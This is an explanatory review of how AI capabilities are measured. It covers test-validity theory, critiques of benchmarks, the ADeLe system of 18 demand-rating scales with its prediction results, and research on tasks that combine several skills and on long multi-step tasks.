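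Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, rather than of the test itself. The same score can be good evidence for a modest conclusion and poor evidence for an ambitious one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this view to machine learning. A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions under which it follows from the score, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

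For the logic puzzles, the argument could run as follows.

| Step | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would solve about 90 percent of new puzzles of this kind | The model hasn't seen the puzzles, and they are a large, representative sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do similarly well on other reasoning tests | Results hold up across tests and scoring methods |
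| Conceptualisation | It is good at reasoning | The tests cover what "reasoning" means |
| Decision | A law firm should use it to check contracts | The benefits outweigh the costs, errors don't fall unfairly on some groups, and its use has no harmful wider effects |

A critic can accept the conclusion about new puzzles but reject the one about contracts. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers long used to track progress. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs, the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse but kept the same ranking. Rankings also carried over well to other sets of images.

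The scoring has flaws too. The challenge gave full marks if any of a program's five guesses matched the label, so guessing "dog", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a dog would count as fully correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but not about their error rates in general.

They add that researchers need a theory of what a construct like reasoning is and how it relates to other constructs. The argument-based view doesn't provide one, so Freiesleben prefers to start with a network. But the argument-based view does require the developer to say what "can reason" implies. If the phrase only means that the model will outperform its predecessor on similar puzzles, ordinary benchmark evidence may be enough.

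### A property that causes the scores

A network of correlations can be consistent with a capability's name even when the test measures something else. Children's shoe size correlates with vocabulary, reading and arithmetic because all four increase with age. Shoe size therefore has many of the correlations we would expect of a vocabulary test, but it does not measure vocabulary.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), avoid this problem with a stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Shoe size is not a valid test of vocabulary because a larger vocabulary doesn't cause larger feet. The logic puzzles would be a valid test of reasoning only if models differed in a property that deserves to be called reasoning and those differences caused their scores to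 differ. If the scores differed because some developers had trained on similar puzzles, the test would be invalid as a measure of reasoning, even if it predicted other benchmarks well.

This view is called *realism* because it treats the capability as a real property. Freiesleben thinks it sets too high a standard for research on language models. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. He still defends talking about capabilities in machines, because it helps people describe and predict what models do.

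But realism does not have to mean that every AI model has a single reasoning mechanism. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and his co-authors argue that statistical models of hidden traits make sense only if the traits are real. They also argue that a trait can explain differences between people without describing a process within any one of them. Similarly, two AI models might differ in reasoning because one was trained better, even if each solves puzzles through a mixture of many smaller mechanisms.

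A realist can also test the claim by experiment. If researchers improve a model's reasoning by a method unrelated to the puzzles, its puzzle score should rise. If they change only its familiarity with the format, the score should stay about the same. Correlations among finished models can't replace these tests, but they can rule out some candidates. For the developer in the example, realism sets the highest standard, and nobody has yet shown that current reasoning benchmarks meet it.

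### Whether any benchmark can stand for general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) doubt that better validation would justify the broadest claims. The title refers to a children's book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold an arbitrary mixture of things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that any benchmark for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" has the same problem, because it contains a finite set of items that particular people collected for particular reasons. Adding more items doesn't change that.

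About 45 percent of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1 percent each came from China and India. The makers of GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing. The result doesn't systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, the company called it an important milestone toward general AI.

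Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but limit them to concrete tasks with a clear context. They would study broader abilities with other methods, such as systematic test suites, audits, error analysis and experiments that remove parts of a system.

The finite size of a benchmark is the weaker part of their argument. A survey of a thousand people is finite too, but it can describe a whole country if the researchers know who lives there and choose people at random. By contrast, nobody has a list of all the tasks that "language understanding" includes, so they can't be randomly sampled. Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that this part of the criticism still holds, since few benchmark makers use random sampling.

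Supporters of capability estimates can reply that a benchmark can predict performance on tasks it doesn't include. ImageNet's rankings of models, for example, carried over to images outside its collection despite its odd categories. The same may be true of other benchmarks, but their makers have to show it. Even then, evidence that rankings carry over to similar tests doesn't establish a general ability.

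Testing only concrete tasks also works poorly for language models, because they have no fixed set of uses. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that users of these models need a broader measure that is still informative about their own tasks.

### Breadth without a hidden trait

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) accept the aim of general evaluation but reject the idea of a hidden trait behind it. They argue that evaluators need *generality*, meaning good performance across many tasks. In their view, evaluators don't need *stability*, the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will always be the right one, or *realism*, by which they mean that a real quantity called intelligence produces the results.

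They define a model's generality as its average performance over an environment of tasks:

generality(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q.

Here f is the model's performance on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the frequency of each task. A realist would replace f(M, t) with g(I(M), t), where I(M) is the model's intelligence and g maps it to performance on each task. Dhar and colleagues see no benefit in adding I. Following Godfrey Thomson's objection to the general factor, they point out that results can correlate merely because tasks have overlapping demands.

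They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" but finds no set of traits that captures the sports' conflicting demands. The third optimises average performance across all three sports and succeeds.

The example assumes much of what it should prove, because it stipulates that no set of traits will work and that the successful engineer knows all three sports in advance. A more informative test would add a fourth sport, tennis, without warning. An average over handball, badminton and polo is a poor guide to performance at tennis, but separate measurements of speed and coordination might predict it.

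The definition also depends on Q because, as with any average, the weight of each task affects how models with different strengths rank. Someone has to decide which mixture of tasks represents the world, and Raji and colleagues' criticism applies to that choice too.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, so they add a measure of how success varies with difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, they define the spread S by

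S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and use 1/S as a direct measure of generality. This works for two models with the same average, where one solves all the easier tasks and the other succeeds here and there. But if one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, the formula makes the weaker model about 11 times as general. The measure therefore makes sense only among models of similar strength. It also needs a common scale of difficulty, and the point on that scale where a model starts to fail looks very much like an ability.

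Their evidence against intelligence tests is that models that do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't always do well on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a reason not to treat ARC-AGI as a measure of general usefulness, but it isn't strong evidence against hidden traits, because people's votes also depend on style and many other pairs of benchmarks correlate well. Someone can also doubt that intelligence is a single trait and still think that models have several real capabilities.

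### What a summary of results leaves out

Even if capabilities are only summaries of results, users can still make predictions from them. The unnamed abilities in SkillEval predicted missing scores slightly better than the named skills did, without anyone having to assume the abilities were real. A summary can also be wrong. If a model has memorised the test, its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks, whether or not a hidden trait exists.

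Saying that a model solved puzzles because it is good at reasoning is circular if "good at reasoning" only means that it solves such puzzles. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know what caused its successes and failures, because more practice with puzzles might raise the score without improving its performance on other tasks.

A summary also can't easily represent an ability that a model doesn't show, such as one hidden by refusals. A low average on dangerous requests correctly describes the model for an ordinary user, but a safety evaluator wants to know what the model would do for someone who got around the refusals.

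## Rating what each task demands

Bean and colleagues advised rating how much of each skill every GSM8K problem requires. Researchers who do this for many tests work in the opposite order from factor analysis. They decide which abilities an item can draw on, rate each item, and then look for the level of demand at which a system starts to fail. Each ability has a name from the start, and one system's answers are enough to estimate its abilities. But the estimates are only as good as the list of abilities and the ratings.

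### Features chosen by hand

In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell and colleagues tried this on results from Animal-AI, a competition in which simulated agents search small arenas for food. They looked for features of an arena that should steadily raise or lower the chance of success, such as the food's size and distance. Agents with the same average score had very different patterns of success and failure.

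A year later, Burden and colleagues added a hand-built statistical model for the same kind of task, with separate abilities for navigation and vision. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the model gives the chance of success for any combination of an agent's capabilities and an item's demands. Bayesian inference then works back from the observed results to the capabilities that could plausibly have produced them.

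Suppose an agent has missed a small piece of food at the far end of an arena. The researchers consider poor vision and poor navigation equally likely explanations. They expect the following success rates in two other arenas (the numbers are invented).

| | Small food nearby | Large food far away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees poorly | 20% | 90% |
| Agent that navigates poorly | 90% | 20% |

The agent misses the small food nearby and reaches the large food far away. An agent that sees poorly would produce this pair of results with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that navigates poorly with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance that poor vision is the problem is therefore 0.72 / 0.74, or 97 percent. The researchers can also predict that the agent will reach large, distant food about 88 percent of the time. They could not have learned any of this from its overall score of one success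 in three arenas. The real method uses the same reasoning to estimate levels of ability instead of choosing between two types of agent.

Someone has to write such a model for each kind of task and label every item. This is feasible for arenas with a few measurable features but much harder for questions on law or chemistry.

### Eighteen scales

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) uses the same 18 demand scales for all tasks, and a language model labels each task. It first appeared in a March 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

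| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental abilities (11) | Attention and search, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences, everyday knowledge |
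| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, volume |

The last two scales cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality measures how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in books or on the internet. If the rating is low, a model may have memorised the answer. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Putting ten simple additions into one item makes a mistake more likely, although the arithmetic is no harder. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

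The rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. In a well-known psychology test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues say this task may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make the levels comparable across scales, they defined each level by how rare success is among people. An item is at level *l* if a random group of 10^*l* people has at least a 95 percent chance of including someone who solves it. If a share p of people can solve the item, the chance for a group of n people is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At level 3, n is 1,000, so p has to be about 0.3 percent. Each further level divides the required share by about ten. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and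 high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

It is safer to treat the levels as an ordered scale whose steps are meant to be even. Zhou and colleagues consider them a ratio scale, on which level 4 is twice the demand of level 2, but this is doubtful. Each level stands for a tenfold drop in the share of people who succeed, so the numbers behave like a logarithm. Level 0 means that nearly anyone can solve the item, not that it demands nothing. The researchers also used the tenfold rule as a guide for writing the rubrics and did not test groups of 100,000 people.

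### Who does the rating

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every item. It received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and then gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. The battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so they would have needed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours to produce all the ratings.

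Five of the preprint's authors checked a sample of 50 items per scale. Three of them rated each item independently, and the group then settled disagreements by discussion or majority vote. Their index of agreement is 1 if the ratings are identical and 0 if they vary as much as random choices would. It averaged 0.83 among the five before the discussion and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings.

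An agreement of 0.86 is good by the usual standards. For two raters on a six-level scale, it corresponds to a typical difference of just under one level, not to 86 percent of the ratings matching. Some differences were much larger. The human raters decided that a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation requires no knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o put it at level 4, perhaps because it counted the biology as medicine.

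### From ratings to a profile

To estimate an ability, the researchers give a model the whole battery and plot its success rate against the demand level. Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail an item that needs little chemistry because it also needs difficult arithmetic. For each level of a scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a falling logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. (Strictly, it is the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number for most models.)

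Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 items, of which it solved 62 percent. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower the model's average to below 40 percent, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. Unlike an ECI score, the 4.3 also wouldn't change if the study included more models.

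A model's 18 abilities make up its profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of any item. In a four-ability example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that it will fail, because the item requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest success, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the item's demands only 1.25. Comparing each ability with its demand also shows that it would help to simplify the part of the item that requires the second ability, or to improve that ability in the model. Raising the third ability from 4 to 5 should make no difference.

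The profiles are least reliable for the strongest models. Some of their estimated abilities are above 5, beyond the hardest items in the battery, so the estimates depend on how the curve continues past those items. The researchers assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give this assumed point half of the total weight in the fit. An ability of 6 or 7 on some scale shows little more than that the battery was too easy for the model.

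### What benchmarks turned out to demand

Evaluators can also use the ratings to examine a benchmark before any model has taken it. For example, one set of civil service exam questions is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but according to the ratings, it also places considerable demands on nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression.

The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with what their items demand. It expressed each match as a percentage, which appears to be the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, had the best match at 40 percent. Nine benchmarks scored 0 percent, including those based on the American admission tests SAT and LSAT.

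These zeros are less serious than they sound, because in the preprint a benchmark is sensitive to an ability only if it has enough items at all levels of that ability. A test of only difficult logic questions would fail that standard, even though nobody could pass it without logic. Still, the result means that many benchmarks can't show where a model's ability ends.

The *Nature* version applies the ratings to a dozen further benchmarks that people have cited as evidence that language models can or cannot reason.

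| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary maths) | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Low | Few |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 2 to 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad maths) | Mostly 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, some volume |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Knowledge of mathematics, volume, atypicality |

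A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gets nearly full marks on GSM8K, 61.8 percent on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3 percent on the hard half. Taken alone, the first and last scores could support opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can reason up to a certain level, which the hard problems exceed. By contrast, GPQA Diamond is harder than the full GPQA because it requires more knowledge, although its reasoning demands are slightly lower.

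They also reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' success collapses as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi get larger. In their ratings, most of the added difficulty is volume, since a tower with more discs requires more moves but not better reasoning for each move. This is a reasonable explanation, though a critic could reply that carrying out a long plan without error is part of reasoning. The ratings can't settle that disagreement, because the rubric writers had already decided to count length separately.

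### What size and written reasoning changed

The study tested 15 models. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from the early Babbage to o1. Five were Llama 3 models from Meta with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The other four were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size. It was high in the largest models and lower in small ones, including DeepSeek's. But in both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly all scales.

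The models trained to reason at length before answering (o1, the smaller o1-mini and the four from DeepSeek) did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They also did better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, even at 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found the improvement in modelling other minds surprising and suggest that written reasoning helps a model separate what is true from what each person in a story believes.

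The finding about other minds comes from only about 300 items. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the two groups of models differ in their training data and in how much they could write. The reasoning models could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000. The researchers asked the other models to reason step by step too, so some of them may have run out of tokens on long problems.

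### Predicting success on single items

Demand levels are useful mainly if they can predict results that researchers don't already have, so Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, but not the text of the question, to estimate the chance that the model will solve the item.

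They compared it with two predictors that do use the text. One receives an average of GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The other is a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question itself.

Each predictor was tested on three kinds of material, in increasing order of difficulty: new items from tasks in its training data, new tasks, and new benchmarks. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a solved item a higher chance of success than a failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. All figures are averages weighted towards the more accurate models.

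| Predictor | New items, known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.747 (0.038) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Word vectors | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

The figures for demand levels come from the *Nature* version, except the calibration error on known tasks, which comes from the preprint. The figures for the other two predictors also come from the preprint.

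On known tasks, the predictor based on demand levels ranks items no better than the Llama predictor, but it trains in about 4 seconds, while the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand levels have an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word vectors do slightly worse than chance. A text-based predictor can learn that a model fails questions containing certain words, which doesn't help when the subject changes. On new benchmarks, the demand levels are also much better calibrated, with predictions off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor.

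Even so, an AUROC of 0.747 means the predictor ranks a failed item above a solved one about a quarter of the time. On new benchmarks, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of items hard enough to make the best models fail.

The ADeLe Team's summary for Microsoft says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on new items from known tasks, which is not a share of correct predictions. On unseen tasks, its AUROC is 0.85. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because always predicting success for o1, which solved 84 percent of the battery, would be 84 percent accurate.

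A much simpler predictor, trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, does surprisingly well. It reached 0.729 on known tasks, 0.704 on new tasks and 0.699 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks it slightly beat the Llama predictor, so the text-based methods were weak baselines. The full set of demand levels improves on the single rating by 0.11 on known tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of what carries over to new benchmarks therefore seems to be a general sense of difficulty.

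The predictions also support the demand levels more directly than they support the 18 abilities, because the random forest doesn't use a model's ability profile. It learns from the model's past successes and failures which combinations of demands lead to failure. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed formula to compare the profile with the demands, the best version scored 0.757 on the battery, while the random forest scored 0.838. The profile is informative, but it leaves out some of the information in the model's results.

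### A list of abilities based on human psychology

The 11 elemental abilities come from an earlier list of 14, based on human psychology, animal research and AI. Such a list may make distinctions that mean little for a language model. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed for this reason, along with abilities that can't be tested through text, such as hearing. They kept terms that people understand because they want the profiles to explain a model's behaviour to its users. They also accept that any list of abilities reflects the culture of the people who made it.

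The choice of list matters a good deal for prediction, although the ADeLe Team says the initial choice matters little if researchers then build predictive models and check which scales are useful. Zhou and colleagues tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals from recall to evaluation, and a list of six common uses of chatbots. On new benchmarks these reached only 0.582 and 0.558, and about 0.71 when combined with the general difficulty rating. ADeLe's list does better than these two, which are much coarser, but a rival list with equally detailed rubrics might do as well. As with factors, good predictions don't show that the scales' names are right.

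The team objects that factors depend on the sample of models. It also argues that finding only one to three abilities is hard to reconcile with how uneven language models are, since they can solve difficult problems and fail easy ones. This unevenness is a reason to look for more dimensions, but it could also come from training on some tasks and not others.

### A language model as the judge

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. They were still the easiest to predict when other language models did the rating, which is evidence against the possibility that GPT-4o's ratings were just predictions of its own performance. The average AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.739 with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, almost the same as with GPT-4o's, and 0.714 with ratings from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which matched people's ratings less closely.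 GPT-4o's ratings also hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions.

These checks show that the method doesn't depend on one particular rater, but they don't rule out errors that all language models share. Human raters could catch such errors, but the five who checked the ratings had helped develop the method, and some questions were beyond their knowledge. Ratings from independent experts in each field would be a better test.

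A rater may also confuse a specific demand with overall difficulty. The scale that contributed most to the predictions, "knowing what one knows", measures how far an item requires solvers to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A rater could easily give a high level on this scale to any question that looks hard. If raters do this, the scale predicts well for the same reason as the general difficulty rating, and a model's score on it is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

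### Demands that occur together

Many of the 18 demands are correlated. The learning and abstraction scale, for example, correlates above 0.8 with two others. Zhou and colleagues reply that two demands are distinct if an item can require a lot of one and little of the other, even if such items are rare in current benchmarks. This is a sensible way to define the scales, but it doesn't help measure the abilities separately when the battery contains few such items.

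Suppose that every item at level 4 for identifying relevant information also requires logical reasoning at level 4. A model that is bad at logic will fail these items, and its estimated ability to identify relevant information will be too low. If the researchers added items that require only the ability to identify relevant information, the estimate would rise even though the model hadn't changed. The *Nature* version acknowledges that its way of selecting items makes the curves depend on the correlations in the battery. A model's estimated abilities therefore depend partly on the choice of items, though not on the other models tested.

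Using only the six most informative of the 18 scales lowered the AUROC on new benchmarks only slightly, from 0.747 to 0.742. Zhou and colleagues advise against dropping the others, because different scales were useful for different families of models. Three inputs that aren't abilities (atypicality, volume and unguessability) alone reached 0.742 on known tasks but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. Benchmark results evidently depend a lot on how familiar, long and guessable the questions are.

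### Stronger models and other kinds of task

The newest models in the study date from around the turn of 2025 and are far behind today's best. Since o1 already solved 84 percent of the battery, current models would probably have few failures from which to estimate their abilities. The battery also has few items easy enough for the weakest models, because the researchers excluded any benchmark on which models like GPT-4 scored 75 percent or more.

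Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for harder items, which would divide the current 5+ level into levels from 5 to 10+. Existing ratings would stay valid, and old models' measured abilities would stay roughly the same because those models would fail nearly all the new items. Rating the new items reliably will be difficult, since a rater that can't solve a problem may also misjudge what it requires.

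The battery is also limited to text questions with short, checkable answers, a format the researchers chose partly so that language models could do the grading. It includes no images, no tasks in which an agent acts over many steps, and few items that demand much verbal expression or social understanding. The scales could in principle cover other formats, but the published accuracy figures apply only to this one.

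Other groups have produced capability scales without this kind of item-level data. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published scales on which experts assign levels to AI systems directly. The ADeLe Team thinks it is more robust to rate tasks and calculate abilities from test results, but accepts that the OECD's scales are simpler and can be useful to policymakers.

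*Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes a planned extension of the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. This would be useful for safety, but the present method doesn't carry over directly. More ability should always make success more likely, so a single falling curve is enough. A propensity such as caution can be too low or too high for a given situation, so it would need a different curve.

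## Tasks that need several capabilities at once

Suppose a company wants a model to read photographed invoices, check the sums and enter the totals in its accounts. The model may do well on separate tests of reading images, doing arithmetic and using software, and still enter the wrong totals.

Elliott's OECD chapter, *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, gives two possible reasons for failure on a task that needs several capabilities. One capability may be too weak for the task, or the system may not combine its capabilities properly. The chapter therefore recommends testing each capability separately to see whether it is good enough, and testing the whole task to see whether the capabilities work together.

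*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which *Tracking AI* cites for the word "integration", treats combining capabilities as a research problem of its own. It says that researchers know how to build individual capabilities but lack a science of integrating them. It leaves open whether the best design is one uniform system, a fixed set of modules or modules that can be rearranged. One of its five-year milestones was that developers would list the capabilities a system needs and then configure ready-made components. Language models have instead moved the field towards the uniform design. Developers no longer have to connect a separate planner to a language module, but they still can't assume that skills measured separately will work together.

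### Two ways for skills to combine

Statisticians have two standard models of a task that needs two skills. One is the multidimensional formula from earlier, which they call *compensatory* because a strong skill can make up for a weak one. With both weights set to 1, it is

P(success) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d).

In the *non-compensatory* model, each skill has to be good enough on its own:

P(success) = σ(θ₁ − d₁) · σ(θ₂ − d₂).

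As before, θ stands for ability, d for difficulty and σ for the logistic curve. The table sets all difficulties to zero.

| Abilities | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 50% | 10% |
| +2 and 0 (weak skill improved) | 88% | 44% |
| +4 and −2 (strong skill improved) | 88% | 12% |

A history question may fit the compensatory model if a student can either remember the date or work it out from other facts. Comparing two bars in a chart fits the noncompensatory model better, because being good at arithmetic doesn't help someone who can't read the bars. The same reasoning applies to ADeLe's four-ability example.

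Under the non-compensatory model, a low score on a combined task doesn't prove that a system is bad at combining skills. If a system uses each of two skills successfully 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it will use both successfully 81 percent of the time. Only a score clearly below 81 percent would suggest that the system also has trouble combining them.

### Experiments on combined skills

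In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from 2024. They collected 100 prompts for each of seven single capabilities, such as coding and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs of capabilities. GPT-4o graded the answers using examples that people had rated, and the researchers converted the grades to a 100-point scale.

In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two single capabilities differed by more than 3 points. Its score on tasks that needed both was lower than either score in 38 of these cases. In the other 20, it was between the two but closer to the lower one. Across all models, the average score was 65.72 on single capabilities and 58.67 on pairs.

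The gap of 7 points probably overstates how much combining skills lowers scores, because most of the paired prompts are different questions and may simply be harder. Two of the pairs allow a fairer comparison because they use Spanish translations of the English prompts. In the published scores, the models averaged only 1.6 points lower on the translated reasoning prompts and 0.6 points lower on the translated image prompts.

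Zhong and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts of two models to improve one skill at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, instructions about images raised the score for image recognition, its weaker skill, by 3.71 points and lowered the score for reasoning by 1.36. The model's score on tasks needing both skills rose by 4.58. Instructions about reasoning raised the reasoning score by 2.85 and lowered the image recognition score by 0.99, and the score on tasks needing both fell by 3.46. We would expect this pattern under the non-compensatory model.

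The evidence from the other model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is weaker. Its image recognition rose by 6.19 points, but its combined score didn't improve. In nine of the ten cases where one skill rose and the other fell, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill. But image recognition was the weaker skill in all ten, so the experiment provides little evidence about other skills.

Robots show a much larger gap. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) reports that Pi0.5, a model that controls robot arms, scored 83.3 and 79.5 percent on single skills with two kinds of robot, but completed only 15.8 and 16.7 percent of new tasks that combined such skills. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) suggests one reason. Even when researchers gave robots the correct order of subtasks, the robots performed later subtasks unreliably because each began wherever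 the previous one had left the robot and the objects, not from the usual starting position. The single-skill tests had covered only the easier starting conditions. Training each skill from a wider range of starting positions reduced the problem.

Models may also learn to combine skills separately from learning the skills themselves. In *TimeThink* (2026), researchers trained a language model to answer questions about time series, such as sensor readings. Its score rose by 0.18 on one group of combined questions, but by only 0.10 on the single skills involved. The researchers argue that better single skills can't explain the larger gain. But if two skills each improve from 80 to 90 percent, the chance that both succeed rises from 64 to 81 percent, a gain of 17 points with no improvement in combining them.

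A comparison within the same study is more convincing. Combined questions gained only 0.04 where earlier training had already shown how to combine the skills, although the single skills improved by about as much. This fits the idea that combining skills is a separate skill, but those questions may also have had less room to improve.

### Several tasks in one prompt

Tasks can interfere with each other even when none depends on another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts. They put several of these questions in one prompt and compared the results with fresh attempts at each question alone. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten GPQA Diamond questions, and smaller open models generally lost more.

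The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when there are more of them. In the open models, reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions, so with ten questions each gets about 29 percent of the reasoning it would get alone. Questions that need little reasoning can still be answered after this reduction, and accuracy did not drop substantially on two datasets of such questions. Accuracy fell most on questions with long solutions. It also fell most on these questions when Li and colleagues cut the reasoning short themselves, which supports the explanation.

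The size of the loss depends on which questions are used. Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points on the full GPQA Diamond with six questions per prompt. The affected questions also differed between models, so an evaluator can't use one model's results to predict which questions another will get wrong.

### Long tasks as chains of steps

The non-compensatory model extends to any number of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error makes the task fail, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent reliability per step, an AI model completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

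Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that completes each step with 99 percent reliability has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent reliability, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let a model handle tasks ten times as long.

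In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's time-horizon data. He found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a task twice as long. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

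Both calculations leave out the possibility that a model fixes its own errors. If a model that is 99 percent reliable on each step notices and fixes half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 percent. If it fixes nine out of ten, the chance is 90 percent, the same as for a model that makes a tenth as many errors and fixes none. One error can also make the next more likely, which has the opposite effect.

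### Errors that lead to more errors

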